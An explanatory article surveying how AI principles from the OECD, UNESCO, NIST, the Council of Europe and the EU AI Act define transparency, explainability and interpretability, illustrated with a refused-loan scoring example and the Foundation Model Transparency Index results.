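# Transparency, Interpretability and Explainability in AI Principles

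## Why AI principles ask for transparency, and who it is for

In the rules and guidelines that governments, companies and professional bodies have written for AI, transparency means making appropriate information about an AI system available to the people concerned, including the fact that AI is in use. The term usually appears alongside explainability and interpretability. Explainability is, broadly, whether a system's outputs can be explained to people. Interpretability commonly means either how well a person can follow a model's workings or how well a person can understand what an output means. These bodies define the terms differently and sometimes contradict one another, so a requirement that a system "must be explainable" is unclear unless it specifies which definition applies.

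The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical procedure that turns inputs (a photograph, a loan application, a typed question) into an output (a label, a score, a paragraph of text). The developer builds the model. An operator, such as a loan officer or a doctor, uses or oversees the system and acts on its output. An affected person is someone the system produces an output about, and she may never operate the system herself. An outside regulator checks whether everyone else follows the law.

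### Why AI systems are hard to see into

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, so someone who wants to know why the program rejected a form can, with patience, find the line that rejected it. In machine learning, the developer chooses a general form for the model and collects examples. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes the resulting rule, which in a large neural network is spread across billions of parameters, and a person reading them one by one will not find anything that looks like a reason. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, a survey of research on the subject, that even experts often do not know precisely how such a system gets from input to output. This also limits what a company can disclose, since it cannot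 honestly describe workings that its own engineers do not understand.

Even a system that would be easy to understand can be opaque if a company treats it as a trade secret. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may know little more about it than the bank's customers do. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe that a model's transparency depends partly on whether a firm built it in-house or bought a proprietary product, and that a regulator without a full view of the suppliers may be unable to assess the model properly. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because, as Mei and colleagues note, attackers can use information about how a system works. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping a system secret for security or commercial reasons.

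Some people do not know that AI is in use at all. An applicant who believes that a clerk read her form has no reason to ask about a model. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed AI ethics guidelines and found that guideline writers wanted organisations to disclose, among other things, that they use AI. They also found a text that linked human dignity to people knowing when they are dealing with an AI.

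These obstacles need different remedies. When an organisation discloses that it uses automated scoring, people learn that the system exists, but its workings remain secret. Publishing all the parameters of a neural network ends the secrecy, but almost no one who downloads the file will understand the network any better.

### The 2019 count

Jobin and colleagues collected 84 AI ethics guidelines, 88 percent of them published after 2016, to see whether they agreed on any principles. They sorted the contents into eleven principles. None appeared in every document, but transparency was the most common, appearing in 73. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each.

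The figure of 73 predates the European Union's AI statute, and it is weaker evidence of consensus than people often take it to be. The researchers counted explainability, interpretability, understandability, communication and disclosure all as transparency, so a company that promised to publish its data practices and a ministry that wanted models a person could follow would each have added one to the total. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) separated the categories in a smaller sample of 21 guidelines, and counted 15 that mentioned transparency or openness and 10 that mentioned explainability or interpretability. At least five of those guidelines therefore called for openness without mentioning explanation.

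The documents in the larger review also differed on what to disclose, including source code, the use of data, the limitations of the system, the evidence for using AI, the person responsible, and the money invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mainly from the private sector. Most documents presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI; some cited legal benefits or trust, and a few tied it to democratic participation. Jobin and colleagues mention that transparency may be popular because it is more a condition for practising other ethical principles than a principle in its own right. That seems right for most of the reasons the documents gave. Nobody can check a system for discrimination, or hold its owner responsible, without information about it, and people who disagree about what fairness requires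 can still agree to ask for that information.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and found that transparency was outside the ten most cited principles in 2014 but had become the most cited by 2018. The paper suggests that public scandals drove such shifts, but does not test this. One example it gives is the 2016 finding of racial disparities in COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Both reviews draw heavily on documents from rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom issued more than a third of the 84 documents in the 2019 sample, and no African or South American country is represented independently.

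### Principles, standards, treaties and statutes

Most of these texts are soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. Corrêa and colleagues put 98 percent of their 200 documents in this category, and even among government documents, fewer than a fifth proposed binding rules. The kind of document therefore matters as much as the wording when interpreting a statement that a system "must" be transparent.

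Voluntary principles are statements of aims that an organisation adopts or recommends. The best known come from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, which adopted them in 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* treats transparency mainly as disclosure. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes OECD recommendations as a political commitment without legal force. They can still affect the law. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their legislation or guidance.

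A technical standard, issued by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is narrower and more exact. It specifies vocabulary, procedures or measurements in enough detail for an engineer or auditor to work from. Following a standard is also voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a widely cited treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It will bind the states and organisations that ratify it once there are five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU,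 which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May of that year. The convention was therefore not yet binding.

A statute binds companies and public bodies within a territory, and regulators and courts can enforce it. The main example is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private companies through the AI Act, so a European firm will encounter them mostly as ordinary EU law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts transparency among four principles that have made it into legislation, along with fairness, accountability and privacy. The book distinguishes three things that are called transparency even in legislation, one of which is the interpretability of the model, and different rules govern each.

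### Who needs to know what

A binding duty to explain still leaves open who should receive the explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues that "explanation" lacks a precise definition because different people in different settings need different kinds. A team at IBM Research, the group behind the paper, illustrates this with a bank's lending process. A loan officer checks the model's recommendation on one applicant by looking for similar people in earlier cases. A refused applicant wants to know a few factors that he could change. An executive has little interest in individual cases and wants assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors. The team chose a different technique from its own software toolkit for each of them. Because the applicants are invented, the scenario makes a good case that the needs differ but a much weaker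 one that these techniques meet them.

Arya and colleagues write that developers want to know where a model is more or less confident, because that is where they can improve it. Operators have to decide how much weight to give each output. In its guidance *Transparency and Explainability*, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks operators to understand the system's error rates and statistical uncertainty, and to consider the particular circumstances of the person they are dealing with.

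The same guidance distinguishes six types of explanation for the affected person, and only one of them, the rationale, covers why the system produced its output. The others cover who is responsible and how to obtain a human review, what data went into the decision, whether the treatment was fair, how safely and accurately the system performs, and how it may affect her and society. The best timing also varies, and the institute notes that an explanation of impact often works best before any decision is made.

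Regulators mostly look at the system and the firm behind it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial supervisors generally expect a firm to explain any model it uses for critical activities, so that they can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firm accountable. Supervisors need more technical detail than customers do. Their concern predates the current wave of AI. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a rating model gives no confidence if the bank's own staff do not understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues review six sets of guidance on managing models, from five countries. Only a couple mention explainability by name, although the duties to document and validate a model plainly require some of it.

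Mei and colleagues warn against trying to satisfy all these people by releasing everything, because too much disclosure can overload readers and even lower their trust.

### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender scores every applicant with this formula:

score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × late payments + 10 × years at current address

The lender refuses anyone who scores below 560. One applicant has an income of 30,000, two late payments on her record and three years at her address. Her score is 500 + 60 − 80 + 30 = 510, so the lender refuses her.

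This simple model has three inputs, and anyone with the formula can check the result on paper. But the applicant has only a letter of refusal, and she may not know that a formula exists. Although the model doesn't have billions of learned parameters to interpret, secrecy and ignorance of the system can still keep her from understanding the decision.

She might ask:

- Did a person decide this, or a computer?
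- What information about me did the lender use, and is it correct?
- What counted against me most?
- What would have to change for the lender to accept me, and how long would that take?
- Who can look at my case again?

The loan officer, who has to act on the 510, might ask:

- How often does a score like this one turn out to be wrong?
- Is there something in her file that the formula leaves out, such as an illness at the time of the late payments?
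- Am I allowed to overrule the score, and on what grounds?

A regulator who inspects the lender might never hear of this applicant, and might ask:

- Does the formula refuse some groups of people more often than others, and does time at an address stand in for something the law protects, such as age or national origin?
- Who settled on 40 points for a late payment and on 560 as the cut-off, and what evidence did they have?
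- Is the formula in the lender's documents the one that its computers run?
- Do refused applicants receive a notice, and a way to object?

An answer that is useful to one person can be useless to another. An error rate over ten thousand past loans helps the officer decide how far to rely on the score, but it doesn't help the applicant with her two late payments. A list of what she could change wouldn't help the regulator, who needs to compare thousands of cases.

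Even her simplest question, "why did you refuse me?", can mean several things. She may want to know which entry on her record took the most points off her score, which is a question about arithmetic. She may want a justification for counting a house move against anyone. Or she may want to know why the cutoff is 560 and not 500. That depends on how much risk the lender chooses to take, so no analysis of the formula will settle it.

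A duty of transparency covers more or fewer of these questions depending on who wrote it. The OECD and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, treat transparency mainly as disclosure. NIST, the US standards agency, defines transparency, explainability and interpretability as three separate properties. ISO, the Council of Europe and the EU treat some of these terms as part of others, though not all in the same way. Others, mostly researchers, see explanation as a process between people and systems over time rather than a fixed property of a model. These positions differ on whether an explanation must accurately describe how the system works, whether it leads people to trust the system to the right degree, and whether it gives them control.

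## Transparency as disclosure: the OECD and UNESCO principles

Principle 1.3 of the OECD Recommendation, "Transparency and explainability", covers two of the three terms together. It applies to "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in an AI system's life, from planning to retirement. If a software vendor had built the scoring formula in the loan example, the vendor and the lender would both be AI actors, each with duties that fit its role.

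In the version in force since May 2024, the OECD asks AI actors to commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure". They should provide meaningful information, suited to the context and the state of the art, for four purposes:

- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do
- to let people know when they are interacting with an AI system, including at work
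- "where feasible and useful", to give affected people plain information about what led to an output, so that they can understand it
- to give people whom an output harms the information they need to challenge it

A lender could largely meet the clause on general understanding with a web page about automated scoring and its usual mistakes. The clause on awareness is more personal, but it requires only that people know the system is there. It also covers only "interactions" with AI systems, so it may not apply to an applicant who sends in a paper form and never interacts with the model that scores her.

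The clause on plain information comes closest to explanation. The information can cover the sources of data or input, the factors, the processes "and/or" the logic behind the output. Read literally, "and/or" lets an organisation choose among these. The purpose of the clause is to help people understand the output, but a lender could cover one item on the list by telling the applicant only where it got her payment record, and she could hardly understand a score of 510 from that.

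### How the OECD explains the principle

The OECD acknowledges in its published rationale, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, that transparency "carries multiple meanings". The first it gives is disclosing that AI is in use. This applies to AI that makes a prediction, recommendation or decision as well as to chatbots, so it covers the applicant with the paper form. The OECD wants disclosure to be proportionate to the importance of the interaction. It adds that the spread of AI may affect how desirable or effective disclosure is, which seems right, since people would mostly learn to ignore notices if every spell-checker carried one.

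Transparency also means enabling people to understand how a system is developed, trained, operated and deployed, so that consumers, for example, can make more informed choices between products. This information covers the system as a whole and is the same for every applicant.

The OECD defines explainability as enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how it "was arrived at". The rationale suggests several ways to do this. An organisation might give the main or decisive factors, describe the data, logic or algorithm behind the outcome, or explain why a similar-looking case turned out differently. The lender could tell its applicant that two late payments took 80 points off her score, or that someone with the same income and time at their address, but no late payments, would have scored 590 and got the loan. Both answers are true, and she can follow them without seeing the formula.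 Neither justifies deducting 40 points for a late payment, because the OECD's definition covers how the lender reached the result, not whether it was right to do so.

The OECD also warns that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate, because the developer may have to cut the variables down to a number that people can understand. The requirement may also harm privacy or security, and the expense may fall hardest on small firms. The point about accuracy applies to interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. It applies much less to post hoc explanations, which come from analysing a finished model and leave its accuracy unchanged, although the explanations may be false.

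The word "interpretability" appears in neither the principle nor the rationale. In a report to its governing council, the OECD (2024) described transparency as including "enabling users to interpret system outputs", but this means making sense of an output, not understanding how the model works. An organisation can therefore satisfy Principle 1.3 with a model that nobody understands, provided it tells people enough about the system and its outputs.

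### The 2019 and 2024 wordings

The OECD rewrote parts of the principle in 2024, and the changes affect what an organisation owes to whom.

| Purpose | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Of AI systems | Of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Awareness | Of interactions with AI systems, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding a result | Affected people should be able to understand the "outcome"; no particular kind of information specified | Affected people should get plain information on data sources, factors, processes and/or logic, "where feasible and useful", to understand the "output" |
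| Challenging a result | People whom the outcome harms should be able to challenge it, using plain information on the factors and the logic | People whom the output harms should get information that enables a challenge; no requirement that it be plain |

The OECD's 2019 principles called for "plain and easy-to-understand information" so that people could challenge an AI system's outcome. The 2024 revision ties that information to understanding the system's output instead, and replaces the word "outcome" with "output". Giardini and Fritz (2024) report both changes backwards in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, a commentary dated the day the OECD adopted the revision. They write that the information now relates to challenging outcomes rather than understanding them, and that the OECD moved from "output" to "outcome".

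The OECD's own rationale could mislead a reader in the same way. It appears on the same page as the 2024 wording, but it still uses the word "outcomes" and presents easy-to-understand information as a way to challenge them. The Recommendation itself is the text to cite because it contains the wording that governments adopted.

The revision came out of a five-year review. The OECD found broad agreement that transparency and explainability matter, but found them complex to put into practice. It proposed clarifying what AI actors should tell people in general, people affected by a system, and people harmed by its outputs. The new text separates these groups more clearly. It also adds "content" to the list of things an AI system may produce, which brings in chatbots and image generators. The OECD also moved traceability (the duty to be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind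 a system) from the safety principle to the accountability principle. An auditor needs those records to check whether a disclosure is true, so the means of checking now come under a different principle from the disclosure itself.

The phrase "where feasible and useful" allows two exceptions. "Feasible" exempts systems whose outputs nobody can plainly explain. The 2019 text arguably implied this exception by asking only for information consistent with the state of the art, but did not state it. "Useful" goes further, because it excuses an organisation that could explain an output if the explanation would not help. That is reasonable for a model that adds up ten thousand tiny influences, since a reader would learn nothing from a complete list. But the OECD does not specify who judges what is feasible or useful, so the decision falls first to the organisation that would have to do the explaining.

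The exception covers only the clause on plain information. An organisation that cannot explain an output should still tell people that AI is in use and give those harmed enough information to challenge the output.

### UNESCO's wider demand

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation is also voluntary, but it starts from human rights, and paragraph 37 describes transparency and explainability as "often essential preconditions" for protecting them. UNESCO argues that liability rules cannot work without transparency, and that secrecy can infringe the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy if it stops people from challenging a decision. It also says that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which AI systems can legally operate. The OECD, by contrast, accepts that explainability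 has drawbacks and allows organisations to weigh them.

UNESCO's paragraph 39 defines transparency in a way close to the OECD's idea of disclosure, as giving appropriate information to the people concerned so that they understand the system and can trust it. UNESCO also expects society to benefit, because public scrutiny can reduce corruption and discrimination. The information can cover how each stage of a system was put in place, which factors affect a specific prediction, and whether safety or fairness measures exist. The OECD would count an account of the factors behind a specific prediction as explainability, so the two texts, though similar, distinguish transparency from explainability differently.

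The larger difference is in paragraph 40. Like the OECD, UNESCO defines explainability as making outcomes intelligible, but it also includes the understandability of the input, the output and "the functioning of each algorithmic building block", along with how each block contributes to the outcome. Many other authors would call this understanding of a system's workings interpretability. UNESCO does not define a building block. If the term means the large components of a lending system, such as a document reader, a scoring model and a cut-off rule, a competent firm can describe each one. If it extends to the inside of a large neural network, nobody can yet give a full account, and UNESCO makes no exception for what is not feasible.

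UNESCO also makes explanation a condition of transparency in serious cases. When an application affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk, a meaningful explanation should come with the decision "in order for the outcome to be considered transparent". If a lender told a family only that it had used AI to refuse their mortgage, it would have disclosed something under the OECD's principle, but the outcome would not be transparent under UNESCO's. Paragraph 41 ties transparency and explainability to responsibility, accountability and trustworthiness, while paragraph 38 deals with access to reasons and review. UNESCO therefore holds the disclosure view only in part, since information may be enough for minor uses of AI but has to include an explanation for serious ones.

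### The dispute over source code

According to the OECD's rationale, transparency "does not in general extend" to disclosing proprietary code or sharing proprietary datasets, because the material may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may be a trade secret or other intellectual property. By contrast, UNESCO says in paragraph 39 that transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets" where there are serious threats to human rights.

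The OECD's "in general" leaves room for exceptions, and UNESCO describes one, so the statements do not flatly contradict each other. They differ on what would justify an exception. The OECD considers whether the material would help someone understand an outcome, and it usually would not help a refused applicant. UNESCO considers how grave the harm might be. A grave harm is likely to be investigated by a regulator, a court's expert or a researcher, who can run the code on thousands of test cases and check whether the dataset leaves out a group of people. The OECD's argument from complexity is weak for these readers. Its argument from trade secrets is better, but it supports confidential inspection more than a ban on inspection.

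UNESCO's wording would permit confidential inspection because it does not specify who should receive the code. It also does not specify how serious a threat must be or who decides, so a government applying the paragraph would have to settle all three questions itself.

Neither text mentions a model's parameters here. This omission matters for machine learning because a neural network stores what it learns in its parameters, so an inspector who received only the code could not reproduce the network's decisions.

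### What disclosure can do

The best argument for the disclosure view is that disclosure is practical. A developer can state what data it used, what tests it ran and where the system fails, even if its own engineers do not understand the system. Outsiders can check whether it has published this information. One document can also serve millions of readers, whereas each output needs its own explanation. Governments already use this approach. The OECD's 2024 report mentions public registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam that track how the cities use algorithms, and a British standard for what public bodies should record about theirs.

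Outside researchers, mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, have made such checks extensively through the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Since 2023 they have scored the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms base their products. The third and most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Some concern how a company built its model, such as where the data came from, how much computing power and water training used, and how the company pays the workers who label data. Others concern the model itself, including its tested abilities and risks, or what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

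The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, since the companies face no common pressure to move in the same direction.

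The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), notes that the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Those four (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) all scored poorly, and without them the average would have been about 49. Companies also cooperated less: 30 percent of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before.

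Some of the decline is still real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a large drop even allowing for stricter indicators. Disclosure is also patchy for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, of which 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no data from outside testers.

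### Disclosure without understanding

A company can publish a lot about its system without helping anyone understand it better. Wan and colleagues found that companies published safety and ability tests more readily than most other information, but often explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. If a model was trained on the test questions, it may be reproducing memorized answers, and a high score would then be weak evidence of its ability.

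Releasing a model does not make a company transparent. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' parameters, yet they scored 32 and 26 because they disclosed little about how they made the models and what happened after release. Companies with downloadable models scored higher on average, but that average combines IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, with DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which averaged 30.

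A company could get a perfect score without answering the refused loan applicant's question, because none of the 100 indicators requires it to explain a particular output to the person affected. The closest indicator concerns the intermediate text that a model generates on the way to an answer, which may or may not accurately describe the model's workings.

A defender of disclosure has two replies. First, journalists, researchers and regulators can read the documents on the affected person's behalf, as the index team does when it turns hundreds of pages from 13 companies into scores that anyone can compare. Second, uninformative disclosure falls short of the principle. The OECD asks for "meaningful information", and a test result without a method is not very meaningful. On this view, the remedy is to demand better disclosure, as the index team did when it made its indicators stricter.

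Both replies are good, but they give up some of the original advantage. It is quick to check whether a company has published a document, but judging whether the document is useful takes expertise and time. The 2025 index took its team a year for 13 companies. An expert who reads general documents on the applicant's behalf also can't tell her why she scored 510. Disclosure works best for questions about the system as a whole, such as what it is for, who built it, and how often it is wrong.

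### Voluntary reports and binding notices

The OECD runs a disclosure scheme of its own. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the process on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, designed to be easier for small firms (OECD, 2026). This version has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy them, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it.

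By late November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, 35 of them from October and November. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea had each reported twice. Mistral AI, one of the companies that had pledged in May, was not on the list.

The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before it publishes them, and it states that taking part is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) relays the OECD's finding, from the early reports, that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That finding is based on the developers' own descriptions of what they do. UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarises several recommendations for later rounds, including that reports should be easier to compare and should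 distinguish what an organisation has done from what it intends to do.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market a provider, and the organisation that uses it a deployer, which corresponds roughly to an operator. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, summarises the duties of each. Providers must tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers have separate duties when they publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), or use AI to read people's emotions or sort them by physical traits. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, adds that AI-generated text on matters of public interest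 also needs a label.

Most of these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the machine-readable marking requirement, while newer systems had to carry the marking from the start, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay applied only to marking by existing systems and not to the other transparency duties, though some summaries describe it as covering every provider. Both dates have now passed. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes.

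Article 50 resembles the OECD's clause on awareness but carries penalties. It requires that people be told AI is present, and a regulator can check compliance by opening the chatbot or scanning the image. It does not require anyone to explain an output. It also does not cover the refused loan applicant, who never talked to the model and was shown no text or image from it, so any notice that a model scored her has to come from other rules.

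## Three separate properties: the NIST definitions

The definitions that keep transparency, explainability and interpretability apart come from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the agency released on 26 January 2023, after workshops and public comment on several drafts. The chapter that contains them, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), links each property to a question:

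- Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system.
- Explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision.
- Interpretability can answer "why" it reached that decision, and what the decision means to the user.

Each question is shorthand for a longer definition. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This definition would cover the refused loan applicant, whom the EU's Article 50 leaves out, if sending a form to a lender counts as interacting with the lender's model. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability is the meaning of the output, given what the system is for.

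Under NIST's definition, interpretability depends on whether users understand what a model's outputs mean for them, not on whether a person can follow its workings. A neural network that nobody can follow could therefore be interpretable, and a one-line formula might not be if its users don't understand what its output means for them.

The shorthand fits the definitions only loosely. NIST's transparency covers not only events, as "what happened" suggests, but also design decisions, training data, the model's structure, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. A model's structure is also part of its mechanism, so a diagram of it would count towards both transparency and explainability.

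### Why NIST pairs the terms

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is "accountable and transparent" and another is "explainable and interpretable", so NIST separates transparency from the two properties that people most often confuse with it.

NIST pairs transparency with accountability because "accountability presupposes transparency". Someone who wants to hold a lender responsible for a bad loan refusal has to know that a model was involved, who chose the cut-off, and who decided to use the model. People also often need this information to get a wrong output corrected. A transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics therefore shows accountability and transparency as a vertical box that relates to all the others.

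Explainability and interpretability both help people who operate, oversee or use a system to understand what it does and how far it deserves trust, but they call for different remedies. NIST suggests addressing a lack of explainability by describing how the system works, in terms that suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. Such descriptions make the system easier to debug, monitor and audit. The usual remedy for a lack of interpretability is to tell people why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation.

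NIST pairs these properties on the stated assumption that people perceive risk in AI because they cannot make sense of its output or put it in context. That must be true of some people, but it is a weak general claim. The loan applicant might understand exactly what her score of 510 means and object all the more to losing 40 points for a payment she missed while ill. She is also not on NIST's list of people the two properties help, since she does not operate, oversee or use the system.

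NIST does not always keep to its own definition of interpretability, which is the meaning of a system's output. It warns that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. That warning fits if interpretability means that a model is simple enough for a person to follow, but it makes little sense under NIST's definition. For example, a lender can tell an applicant what a credit score of 510 means without changing the score.

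### Where the revision stands

These definitions belong to version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST is replacing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, according to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). None of those subjects appears in the three definitions.

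On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. SI stands for super intelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. The framework is probably not limited to such systems, because NIST's general page about its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the same label. The draft may still change, so citations of NIST's definitions should include the version number.

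### The psychology behind the split

Computer scientists often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, but Broniatowski (2021) argues that they should not. His report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, written for NIST two years before the framework came out, draws the distinction from experimental psychology. He starts with what happens in the mind of the person looking at the model's output, whereas earlier definitions mostly treated both terms as features of the model.

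His argument relies on fuzzy-trace theory, an account of how people remember information and use it to make decisions. According to the theory, a person who reads a number or a text stores it in several forms. The verbatim form keeps the exact detail, while the gist is the simple meaning, which depends on what the person already knows and cares about. People form the two in parallel, rather than deriving the gist from the verbatim form. When they make a decision, they prefer to rely on the least precise form that still lets them make a useful distinction.

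Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at about 6 percent. A beachgoer may remember the figure, but she acts on the gist, "essentially no chance of rain", and goes to the beach. A meteorologist who can read the model's equations might recognise signs of an approaching cold front, decide that rain is a real possibility, and choose differently.

Gists also differ in precision. The crudest separate none from some, and finer ones separate less from more. Broniatowski illustrates this with four imaginary models that label online behaviour as malicious or harmless. Although the gists of their accuracy figures are simple, it can take a lot of knowledge to see them. One model is right 52.4 percent of the time. An expert who knows that the two labels are equally common would see the gist as "no accuracy", since tossing a coin would do about as well. Another model is right only 26.7 percent of the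 time, and a novice would rank it last. The expert would notice that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3 percent of the time, so its gist is "some accuracy".

For Broniatowski, an explanation is a fairly detailed mental representation of the mechanism that produced an output. It is closer to the theory's verbatim form than an interpretation is, though not quite the same. An interpretation is a gist that connects the output with the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. People judge an explanation against how the system works, and an interpretation against what the system is for.

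His shortest example is the "check engine" light in a car. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation for the driver is that she should take the car to a mechanic.

A medical example shows how much explainability and interpretability can differ. A model estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. To explain this output, the system could list the weight it gives to fever, cough, swollen lymph nodes and other symptoms, and show how they add up to that probability. To help the doctor interpret it, the system could report that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance if used unnecessarily. The doctor can act on this information without seeing the weights, or overrule the recommendation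 if she knows that this patient is unusually prone to bacterial infections.

### Differences between people

Psychologists can measure differences in how much detail people want and what they can do with it. People who are good with numbers make better sense of percentages and fractions. People who enjoy mental effort tend to answer more consistently than those who prefer to follow their gut feelings when a researcher puts the same choice in different words. Broniatowski also cites a study in which users with a background in computer science were more likely than others to link finding a system useful and trustworthy with understanding how it worked.

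In the research he reviews, experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least within their own field. This does not support the conclusion that experts want the mechanism and everyone else wants the gist. Experts differ from novices in knowing which details they can ignore. NASA engineers who decide about cargo launches, for example, think in categories as crude as "costly" and "costless".

Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability can work for everyone. A useful measure would have to account for the skills and personalities of its audience.

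The evidence for the general theory is extensive, but most of what he reviews concerns texts, medical risks and ordinary numbers. He cites preliminary data for the more specific claim that people distinguish explanations from interpretations in the way he describes. He also reports that people have more trust and confidence in models whose output conveys the gist. Greater trust is a benefit only when the output deserves it, and experiments on reliance show that this benefit often does not follow.

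### Four principles for explanations

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose what a system has to do to count as explainable. Theirs is also a NIST report, and Broniatowski was one of its seven authors. The principles apply only to systems that somebody intends or requires to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes, or both.
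- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions that its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The "explanation" principle sets no standard of quality. A lender's system that gave low income as the reason for every refusal would satisfy it, even when that reason was false. The next two principles are meant to rule out such explanations. An explanation can meet the "meaningful" principle for one audience and fail it for another, and Phillips and colleagues add that what people find meaningful changes as they get used to a system.

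Explanation accuracy, which researchers usually call faithfulness, is different from decision accuracy. If a model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and the lender describes exactly how the model reached that decision, the explanation is accurate even though the decision is wrong. A model's decision can also be correct while the explanation given for it is false.

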